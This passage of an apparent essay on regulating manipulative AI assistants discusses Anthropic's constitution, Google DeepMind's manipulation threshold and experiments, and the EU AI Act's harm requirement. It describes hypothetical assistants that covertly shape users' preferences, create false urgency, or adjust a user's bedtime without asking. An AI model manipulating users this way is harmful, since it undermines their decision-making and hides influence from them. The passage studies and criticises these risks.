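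The constitution accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping the user find support elsewhere. But an assistant could shape what its user would endorse, which is the weakness that Mele's example of the brainwashed philosopher exposed. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against their own users, for instance by having it create false urgency. That ban protects an extender's user better than a default that the maker can switch off.

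Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards. The manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. That threshold is even higher than the AI Act's. It could cover a campaign to swing an election, but is unlikely to cover an assistant that makes one man give up his choir.

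The company's tests make finer distinctions than its threshold does. In 2026 its researchers reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the techniques did not reliably predict the size of the change. A maker could therefore miss effective influence if it counted only manipulative sentences, and failed manipulation if it measured only effects. The experiments used short encounters, so they provide little evidence about an extender that has had years to learn about its user.

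All these rules are promises that a company can change, and its model may not follow them. Anthropic's constitution forbids manipulation, for example, but that doesn't show how often Claude complies.

### Wrongs without harm

The AI Act covers likely harm as well as actual harm, but it leaves out harmless acts that Douglas and Cassinadri count as wrong, such as secretly brightening Lucien's dreams. In a 2024 paper on persuasive AI, Google DeepMind researchers similarly distinguished harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process, which can undermine people's decision-making even when they end up better off.

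There are good reasons not to fine a company 7% of its turnover for every such wrong. The European Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. A court can also investigate harm, whereas experts still disagree about which influences bypass reasoning. Without a harm threshold, makers might remove the buzz from Ilari's watch to be safe.

But harm is a poor threshold for influences that work slowly. A user may not notice them or may come to approve of them, and the maker holds the records that would show what happened. So the person who most needs the law's help may have the least evidence of harm. By the time a regulator could show that Reko's assistant had damaged his life, he might have lost touch with everyone in the choir.

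The penalty could depend on harm even if the duty doesn't. Consumer law already works partly this way, since EU rules against misleading and aggressive selling have no threshold of significant harm. A regulator could order a maker to disclose a hidden influence, or to stop it until users agree, and keep the largest fines for cases where serious harm is likely. Girardi got an order of this kind without having to show that Emotiv had misused his recordings. In Reko's case, the maker would have to stop adjusting his bedtime until it had asked him, even if he was sleeping well.
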